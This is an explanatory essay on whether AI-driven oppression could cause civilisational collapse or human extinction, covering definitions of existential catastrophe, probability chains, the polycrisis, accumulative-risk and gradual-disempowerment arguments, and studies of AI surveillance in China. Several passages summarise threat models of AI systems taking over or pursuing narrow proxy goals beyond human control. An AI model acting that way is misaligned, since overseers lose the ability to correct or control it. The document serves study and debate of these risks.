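# Could AI-driven oppression lead to the collapse of civilisation and human extinction?

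## What oppression, collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe mean

AI-driven oppression is the use of artificial intelligence by a ruler or a small group to control, exploit or silence a population. Writers on the subject discuss tools such as sensors that follow people everywhere, software that detects lies, and weapons that need no soldiers. Some of them argue that people using AI could come to dominate whole countries or the whole world, that societies ruled this way could break down, and that the breakdown could end in the death of every human being or a future about as bad. The everyday words for these steps are imprecise, so it is easy to confuse one step with the next.

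The worry that oppression could become permanent is older than AI. Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell predicted in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that a few great powers, unable to conquer one another, would go on ruling the world between them. He thought humanity might be heading away from "general breakdown" and towards "an epoch as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treated the idea as a question for risk analysis, asking whether a totalitarian world state could last indefinitely. Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) listed "robust totalitarianism" among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) classed a permanent dystopia alongside extinction as a way for humanity to lose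 its future. Orwell's contrast between breakdown and stability still matters because evidence that a tyranny would last tends to make its collapse less likely, and vice versa.

### Tyranny and totalitarianism

Tyranny is rule by one person or a small group whom the ruled can neither restrain nor remove. Oppression can occur without tyranny. For example, an elected government may use AI to silence a minority and still lose the next election. Totalitarianism is tyranny that tries to control every part of life through surveillance, terror and an official ideology. Caplan uses a longer list of features from the historian Richard Pipes, which includes an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Caplan traces all these features to the aim of remaking human beings. People resist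 being remade, so the rulers have to carry out their threats on an enormous scale. Rulers who only want to stay in power need far less brutality. An authoritarian government wants obedience and leaves much of private life alone. China's government did this after Mao's death in 1976, when Deng Xiaoping reduced the role of ideology and in effect privatised farming while the country remained a dictatorship.

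The difference between the two is a matter of degree. Lenin set about transforming Russian society as soon as he had power, whereas the Nazi state tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the Second World War. AI may make the two harder to tell apart. A ruler who can watch everyone cheaply might get totalitarian control with few arrests, and anyone looking only for mass terror would miss it.

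Rule by people using AI also differs from rule by AI systems, and Dafoe lists the two dangers separately. In robust totalitarianism, power moves from the public to elites, especially leaders, who keep it with AI's help. The other danger comes from broadly superhuman systems that are "not fully aligned with human values". The two differ in whose purposes the system serves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its makers intended. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the danger of a rogue system but may do nothing about a tyrant, and may even help one. The two dangers can also mix, since a ruler or a whole society that hands every decision to machines could end up governing in name only.

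### Collapse

The most widely used scholarly definition of collapse is political. *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, by the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988), says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had held that level, or been moving towards it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter counts the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades. The signs include less central control, less specialised work, less trade, less sharing of information and a smaller territory under any single government. The definition applies to societies of any size, including settled farmers who go back to foraging. It does not require deaths, though they often accompany collapse. Estimates of the population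 loss in Greece after the Mycenaean palaces fell, around 1200 BC, range from 75 to 90 percent.

Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, defines collapse much more strictly, as an event in which almost all of the world's critical systems produce little or none of their usual output at the same time for over six months. These systems are industrial agriculture, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government.

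The fall of Rome counts as a collapse under Tainter's definition but not under hers. Tainter calls the Roman Empire the prime example of collapse. It split permanently in 395, the western half lost province after province, and the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. Those 81 years count as "a few decades" only on a generous reading. But the eastern half kept its emperor and government, and societies in China and the Americas carried on, so the failure was nowhere near worldwide.

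For an argument about tyranny, a workable definition of collapse lies between these two: a rapid and lasting loss of a society's government, economy and basic services, often with a large fall in population. Each use of the word then needs to state the scale. Ancient collapses can provide evidence about whether oppression brings a society down. They provide much less evidence about extinction, because the fall of one society leaves most of humanity alive, and a collapse that endangered the species would have to be close to Rodriguez's kind. Taking the frequency of collapse from ancient empires and its severity from a global shutdown mixes two meanings of the word.

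One of Tainter's signs of collapse is less regimentation of behaviour. A tyranny that collapses in his sense has therefore lost much of the control that made it a tyranny, at least over its old territory, although the warlords who follow may be just as cruel.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. If the survivors were too few or too scattered to have children, extinction would come only when the last of them died. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the concern is dying out early. She adds that *Homo sapiens* could disappear without a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into another intelligent, sentient species.

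Greaves also explains why extinction alone is too narrow. A nuclear war might leave a small population living permanently at subsistence level. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in wretched conditions. Humanity would survive in both cases, yet the loss could be comparable to extinction. The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers these cases, and Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom refers to the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

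Ord distinguishes three forms by what humanity gets locked into:

- extinction, a world without humans;
- unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation;
- unrecoverable dystopia, a world with civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

He sorts dystopias further by whether the people living in them want them. The kind that a tyrant would impose is an enforced dystopia.

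In a passage reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord says a tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe if entering it was a turning point that closed off almost all of humanity's potential. When such a regime ends, people are much likelier than before to fall into extinction or collapse, and much less likely to flourish. How long the regime lasts does not settle the matter, and it need not be impossible to escape. If it ends with all the chances for success still open, Ord calls it a dark age instead.

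The Khmer Rouge had, by Caplan's account, the highest death rate per head of any totalitarian regime, and 75 percent of Cambodia's population was still alive after three years of its rule. This was a catastrophe for Cambodians but not an existential catastrophe, because the damage to humanity's long-term potential was neither global nor permanent.

Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and falls after 300 years. By Ord's test, this is a dark age if the survivors have roughly the prospects that people had before, with enough people, knowledge and resources and no new danger. It is an existential catastrophe if the regime has used up or destroyed what they would need to recover, even though the 300 years of suffering are the same in both cases.

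Finally, the dictatorship might last until an asteroid or other outside disaster kills everyone. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe, even though the rulers did not do the killing, because humanity never regained its potential. The case for this is strongest if a free society would have deflected the asteroid or settled other planets in time. If the disaster would have killed everyone anyway, it is harder to argue that the takeover decided humanity's future.

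The test is harder to apply while a regime is still in power than in hindsight. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI has locked in permanently. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. In another of her cases, the regime is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. She thinks this should count as an existential catastrophe from the start, and proposes a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. An event qualifies if it wipes out a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests a threshold of 90 percent, or perhaps 50.

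Suppose a free future is worth 100, and both immediate extinction and a permanent dictatorship are worth 0. If humanity was sure of a free future before a takeover that leaves a 1 percent chance of escape, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If humanity then did escape, Greaves would say that an existential catastrophe had been followed by an equally large piece of good fortune. So a 300-year dictatorship that a historian might call a dark age could still be an existential catastrophe to the people who watched it begin, if it looked almost certain to be permanent. Greaves's definition is more useful for deciding what to prevent, since nobody makes that decision with hindsight. It also allows a regime to qualify without lasting forever, which matters because 80,000 Hours plays down the risk on the ground that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be "truly perpetual".

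### The chain and its branches

The full argument about oppression is a chain of conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance that a particular house burns down this year is tiny, but the chance that it burns down given that the kitchen is already on fire is not. Write D for domination by people armed with AI, C for a collapse that follows it, and X for extinction that follows the collapse. P stands for "the probability of" and the upright bar for "given". Then:

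P(D, C and X) = P(D) × P(C | D) × P(X | D and C)

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of domination, times the probability of collapse given domination, times the probability of extinction given that collapse. The steps need not be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account. For illustration, if every factor were one in ten, the chain would have a probability of one in a thousand, so the final outcome can be unlikely even when each step seems quite possible. Sienicki and Sienicki stress the same point without numbers, arguing that disruption does not imply collapse, that collapse does not imply extinction, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest.

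The last factor includes D as well as C because a collapse after a tyranny may differ from a collapse after a pandemic. Rodriguez thinks extinction is fairly unlikely even after a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people, but this conclusion rests on assumptions about how many people survive and how much damage surrounds them. The survivors of a tyranny might be in a better or worse position than Rodriguez assumes.

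Two branches skip collapse altogether. In direct mass killing, written D → X, the rulers or their weapons kill everyone while the state still functions. In permanent rule, written D → L, the regime reaches lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can any longer change from within or without. That is an unrecoverable dystopia, and billions of people may be alive in it. If E stands for an existential catastrophe in any of Ord's three forms, the whole danger once domination has happened is:

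P(E | D) = P(C | D) × P(E | D and C) + P(no C | D) × P(E | D and no C)

The collapse term in the sum covers both extinction and a ruined world that never recovers. The term without a collapse covers direct killing and permanent rule. Sienicki and Sienicki, who divide AI risk in general in much the same way, warn that one can drop the no-catastrophe term only if one is prepared to set its probability to zero. A sceptic who proves that people would survive any collapse has therefore answered only part of the argument. If tyrannies turn out to be fragile, P(C | D) rises but permanent rule becomes less likely, so the same historical fact can push the total in both directions.

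Tyranny may also do harm as a risk factor, meaning something that does not itself destroy humanity but makes other dangers more likely to do so, much as high blood pressure makes strokes more likely. In a pandemic, for example, tyranny is a risk factor if P(X | pandemic and D) is greater than P(X | pandemic and no D). One reason to expect this, Caplan argues, is that pointing out a looming disaster under totalitarian rule comes close to dissent, so bad news reaches leaders slowly or not at all, and a few leaders' quirks decide the fate of millions. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan warns against overstating this, because Stalin also got nuclear weapons amazingly fast by making them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. A tyranny could thus be worse than a free society at noticing a plague but better at forcing everyone to fight it once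 its ruler took it seriously.

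## Arguments that AI's social harms could build up to catastrophe

Some writers argue that AI's social harms could together destroy humanity's prospects, even if no AI system rebels and nobody sets out to rule the world. They point to harms that AI already causes or soon could, such as surveillance, disinformation and unemployment. Oppression appears in all their arguments, sometimes as one of the causes and sometimes as the final state.

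### Bales's polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause one. His argument has three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- INTERACTION: acting together, these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

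Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, begins by assuming a world much like today's. Power stays spread among many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues its goal without limit. Meanwhile, AI becomes far more capable and spreads through the economy and the armed forces. He does not defend these assumptions, so his conclusion applies only to futures that begin this way.

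The harms Bales lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents in critical infrastructure, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. HARMS can be true even if not all of them happen. It is the easiest of the three claims to accept, and AI progress has made it easier. For example, language models have become better at hacking since February 2025, when Bales finished the paper and could still call their abilities rudimentary.

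INTERACTION is more ambitious. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that average losses always add up, whether or not the areas of loss are connected, so the argument has to claim that connections make the individual losses bigger. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals and a wave of disinformation would each do 10 units of harm alone. If false reports delay the repairs and the attack ends up doing 25 units, the total is 35 rather than 20.

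Connections between systems can also make extreme outcomes more likely without changing the average. Suppose each of two power grids has a 10 percent chance of failing this year. If the grids are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If they run the same flawed software and always fail together, the chance is 10 percent. The average number of failures is 0.2 in both cases. When many systems fail at once because they share a cause, this is called correlated failure. It matters more for catastrophe than the average number of failures does.

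Bales's main reason to expect AI's social harms to interact is that some could weaken society's capacity to deal with the others. He describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract, and people who fail to get into a small, rich elite may try to overthrow that elite with support from an alienated public. A run of emergencies could exhaust institutions, much as the peaks of covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Elites might fail to act because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from much of the damage. And disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

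Each of these mechanisms is credible on its own, and some could form feedback loops. For example, disinformation might damage the economy, and people who lost their jobs might then be more receptive to it. But harms can also offset one another. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to understand the worst scenarios, so he has not shown that the bad interactions would outweigh the good ones.

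For CATASTROPHE, Bales describes three possible endings, of which extreme power concentration is the closest to AI-driven oppression. In this scenario, a few people, companies or countries take most of the gains from AI. Autonomous weapons and surveillance give autocrats unprecedented power, while a confused and divided public cannot coordinate to stop them. The result could be totalitarian states, monopolistic corporations, or a handful of nations holding almost all geopolitical power. Bales thinks widespread suffering could easily follow, and that such a world would be unlikely to reach the flourishing future otherwise possible. But this would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. Bales says elites might use their power to keep control, but he gives no other reason to expect permanence and instead makes it a condition ("if extreme power concentration persists long term").

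This ending is also hard to reconcile with INTERACTION. The harms get worse because states lose the capacity to respond, yet a totalitarian regime needs a very capable state. Bales answers that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or that a weakened state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. The coup route is possible, but it adds a step, since the new rulers would have to restore the capacity that the polycrisis had destroyed.

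In the ending that Bales calls systemic control loss, humans lose control without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to competitors. The systems pursue their owners' narrow interests, or easily measured targets, such as GDP, that are only loosely connected to wellbeing. People struggle to intervene because they have lost the necessary skills, and any group that reduces its reliance on AI while others don't falls behind.

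The last ending is a takeover by AI systems. Bales leaves the case for that danger to other writers and argues only that a polycrisis would make a takeover easier, because AI would already hold much of the power and a divided society would be slow to notice. He adds that concentrated power may be easier to seize, which some historians think is why the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America. This is the only ending in which he mentions extinction, as a possible result of a takeover. He also says that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, which would make the polycrisis a risk factor for extinction, but he does not develop the idea.

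### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could destroy humanity's future. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

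She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and grows as each failure overloads something else. At some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. The early stages have precedents. Small trading errors have set off chains of automated responses in financial markets, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.

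She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break in through household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The catastrophe then unfolds in stages:

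1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts cut off essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots spread. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order.
4. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the new conditions, and health care and communications begin to fail too.
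5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to mount a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh writes that at this point recovery is extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. Surveillance and lost rights help make society vulnerable by weakening trust in institutions, but the blackouts cause most of the damage. The scenario therefore gives more support to the claim that oppression could worsen a collapse than to the claim that it would cause one.

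Kasirzadeh asserts that the collapse would be irreversible but does not show it. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or a permanent worldwide collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites covid, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a modern collapse could be worldwide, and so closer to the kind Rodriguez defined than to the fall of Rome. But it does not show that survivors could never rebuild, and the world was able to recover from covid.

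Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulation. But she leaves the critical thresholds to later research. Until someone specifies them, observing present-day society cannot show how close it is to collapse.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The more important reason is that these systems have always needed human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

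Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. People have money to buy things like coffee mostly because their work is useful. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, workers lose their income, and production stops responding to what they want. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose to competitors that don't. Expecting automation speeds this up, because people don't want to spend years learning a skill that will soon be worthless.

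Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This limited the harm it could do. AI systems that produce ideas and pass them on among themselves would remove that limit.

States have so far needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed with machines would be in a similar position, and it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The extreme case Kulveit and colleagues describe is a totalitarian state that pursues its own survival and treats people as threats or inconveniences.

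Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to simply notice the process and stop it, because using one system to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy goods, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

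Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the world, while in absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run industries might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Because the loss of influence would be "global and permanent", and because human flourishing takes substantial resources, they conclude that extinction is a plausible result. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement in 2024 was that there is a 50 percent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction.

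The weakest step is from relative to absolute disempowerment. If people control all of the world's output today, and output grows a hundredfold while their share falls to 2 percent, they will have twice as much to live on as now. If their share falls to 0.1 percent, they will have a tenth as much. Losing influence therefore leads to hunger only if people's share falls faster than output grows, or if people need things that growth cannot multiply. Land is the best example, and it makes the danger real. But Kulveit and colleagues give no reason to expect people's share to fall faster than output grows. They also do not show that everyone able to set aside some farmland and energy for people would fail to do so.

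Their argument complicates the idea that oppression leads to collapse. They observe that even abhorrent systems in the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. AI could remove that dependence, which would make an oppressive order less likely to collapse. Extinction would then have to come from neglect or killing while the machines kept working.

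### How the endings differ

Bales mostly describes permanent rule or permanent drift, in which people survive in a bad world. Kasirzadeh describes a collapse with no recovery. Only Kulveit and colleagues present extinction as a plausible result of the social process without an AI takeover.

The three arguments support one another less than they seem to. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires power grids, markets and automated services to break down, while the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues requires them to work so well that nobody needs human labour. A worldwide blackout in 2040, for example, would be terrible, but it would also stop the machines that had been displacing people, and survivors would again depend on one another's work. Both processes could still happen, either in turn or in different regions. But evidence that advanced economies are fragile supports Kasirzadeh's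 argument and counts somewhat against that of Kulveit and colleagues, so anyone estimating the overall danger cannot count it in favour of both.

### Objections and replies

The most direct criticism comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only feedback that makes the harm worse, and leave out the protest, political conflict and reform that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces next may be harder to ignore, because many are skilled professionals who are better placed to organise.

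He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over technology, and the United States has regulated lightly, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in each. The mere expectation of powerful AI might provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

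Jedlička is right that these accounts give resistance too small a role, but he overstates how completely they leave it out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it, so resistance makes the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution at some length and argue that AI-equipped police could predict unrest and shut it down. They also propose reforms, including taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. They would answer the point about different countries by saying that a country which gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that do not.

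The main disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work, which depends largely on timing. Strikes and mutinies put pressure on employers who need workers and rulers who need soldiers, so they become less effective as AI takes over the work. Jedlička's historical cases come from societies that still needed nearly everyone, and even there, he concedes, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. These cases show that people resist early, while they still have leverage, but are weaker evidence about what people could achieve later.

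If Jedlička is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but a bad ending is still a real possibility. He expects conflict, possibly violent, between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and even set a society's path permanently. He also accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment much as the gradual scenarios describe, and that events could follow those scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolution.

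Sienicki and Sienicki divide each route to catastrophe into steps and ask what barrier could stop each one. On an acute route, a hazard has to have real effects, spread widely, continue despite intervention, and become a catastrophe for civilisation, and then every attempt at survival or recovery has to fail. On a gradual route, people have to hand over authority, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Sienicki and Sienicki require separate evidence for each step, so research on linked networks can support the claim that failures spread, but not the claim that people could never recover from them.

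All three arguments fall short of this standard because they do not show that the harm would be permanent. People who delegate decisions to AI are not permanently disempowered if they can still replace the system or change its instructions. To show that concentrated power would permanently disempower people, an argument must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. A society's failure to recover within a century does not show that it never will.

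A defender can fairly reply that nobody can have direct evidence of a process that ends in extinction before the extinction happens. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this and suggest studying the earlier transitions in the process. Researchers could measure how often people detect a dangerous system in time, how often they manage to stop it, and how well essential services recover after a failure. They should also check whether apparently separate safeguards rely on the same network or institution, since those could fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki are similarly cautious about hoping that institutions will adapt. Aviation and nuclear power became safer as regulators learned, which shows that adaptation is possible, but not that it will come soon enough for AI.

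Bales avoids much of this criticism by claiming only that a polycrisis deserves further study. He compares his work to NASA's planning for failed missions, in which engineers study failures that are plausible enough to matter without showing that any of them will occur. He deliberately leaves out benefits, such as the possibility that AI will help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. That is reasonable when deciding what to investigate, but a list of possible harms without the offsetting benefits can't show how likely a catastrophe is. Whether a merely plausible catastrophe also justifies costly precautions is a separate question.

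Several papers from 2026 discuss gradual disempowerment, but most extend the idea rather than test it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) builds on it to study how people gain and lose control over AI. The paper also draws on earlier work by Bales, who distinguished domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, from disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Neither term quite describes a human tyrant who uses AI as a tool.

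*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that the process could get past public opposition if institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge AI systems' decisions. This would partly answer Jedlička, because people who cannot assess a decision are badly placed to organise against it. But it would have to happen in most institutions before the public objected.

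*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds evidence about individuals by examining real conversations with chatbots for signs that users are losing their grip on reality or on their own values. It treats deference to AI as harmful only when it leads to such distortions. These distortions are relevant to the larger scenario because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing results that fit human values less well. The same paper describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything that happens to one user, so even strong evidence about chatbot users would support only an early part of the argument.

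The later parts are harder to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It warns that control could slip away in steps too small to notice until people had already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. They leave open how to tell useful help from harmful displacement, and when the loss of human influence becomes critical.

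## How AI could let a few people dominate the rest

No ruler can personally watch, arrest or tax a whole country. Rulers rely on soldiers, police officers, informers and clerks to do that work, and have very little power if those people stop obeying. The probability of domination, P(D) in the chain, therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do their work and on whose orders it follows.

### Rulers' dependence on enforcers

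In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied the day after firing on demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed on its third day. In August 2024, Bangladesh's generals decided that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country the next day.

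Enforcers often do obey, though. In 1989 the commander of China's 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced and later imprisoned him, and his troops were among those who shot civilians on the way to the square. When protests spread across Iran in January 2026, the authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's yearly survey of internet freedom. Some estimates of the deaths reach 30,000.

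Whether mass refusal can bring down a ruler depends on how many people refuse compared with how many the ruler needs. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 obedient people to control a country but can fully count on only 20,000. The ruler has to keep paying, persuading or frightening the other 80,000, and the regime falls if they refuse together. If AI cuts the number needed to 15,000, the loyal 20,000 are enough. AI can therefore remove mass refusal as a check on tyranny long before it can replace every enforcer.

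### Surveillance with few watchers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. Cameras alone save little of this labour. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of Chinese surveillance, points out that millions of cameras are far less useful if nobody can monitor them in real time. The Skynet network it describes had 20 million cameras. If one guard could follow 50 screens, Skynet would need 400,000 guards at any moment, or 1.2 million across three daily shifts. Software that recognises faces and number plates eliminates most of those jobs.

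China has gone furthest in building such systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises reports on two of them. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour that the authorities associate with instability. Sharp Eyes combines cameras, number-plate readers and maps. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a method, patented by a police academy in Fujian, that uses sound sensors, cameras and official reports to flag a gathering as it starts to form. The patent does not show that the method works, but institutions across China proposed similar systems over the same year. The organisation HRIC (2026) reports that the Chinese firm Geedge Networks is developing software that estimates a person's "political risk" before they take any public action.

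Language models extend surveillance to speech and writing that the police could not previously understand. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *The party's AI* that the Chinese state is funding models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring communication in those languages. Commercial models handle these languages poorly because the market is small. Police used to need informers who spoke the language, and who were likely to have friends and relatives among the people they informed on.

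None of this shows that surveillance prevents unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to measure whether it does in *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial-recognition purchases by Chinese local governments. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 sales by facial-recognition firms to police and other security agencies. In one contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

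Unrest led to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the opposite effect hard to measure, because the places with the most police AI are also the places with the most trouble. Beraja and his co-authors got round the problem with the weather. They used 18 weather variables, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. They then tested whether the same conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. Leaving out the terms that adjust for place and date, their model is:

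Unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is the stock of AI that police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the predicted unrest. The basic estimates were 0.92 for b₂ and −0.23 for b₃. A one-unit rise in "weather" raised unrest by 0.92 units in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 units, a quarter less, in a prefecture one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was half or more. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

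This is good evidence for a modest claim. The basic estimate of b₃ is imprecise and statistically significant only by a lenient standard, though adjusting for population strengthens it. The unrest data come from news reports, so police who are good at stopping protests might also be good at stopping coverage of them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that they found the same pattern for more and less sensitive events. They also do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least so far. Preventing a quarter of the extra protests in a bad season is useful to a mayor, but we can infer little from it about whether the police could stop a national uprising.

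*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a later paper presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the finding of Beraja and his co-authors with a different method and far more data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Camera density by itself made no reliable difference to a city's total. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, and some protests may just have moved a street or two away. The proposed explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they stand, while facial recognition lets police identify people to visit before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may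 differ in other ways.

It is less clear whether this makes repression cheaper. Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties as they adopted digital surveillance at different times, and found that it increased both public security spending and arrests of political activists. The police can hire fewer patrol officers and still spend more, since the equipment costs money and they have more suspects to deal with. Xu's theory is that a government that cannot tell its enemies from everyone else has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example with benefits for all. Once it can identify its enemies, it can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

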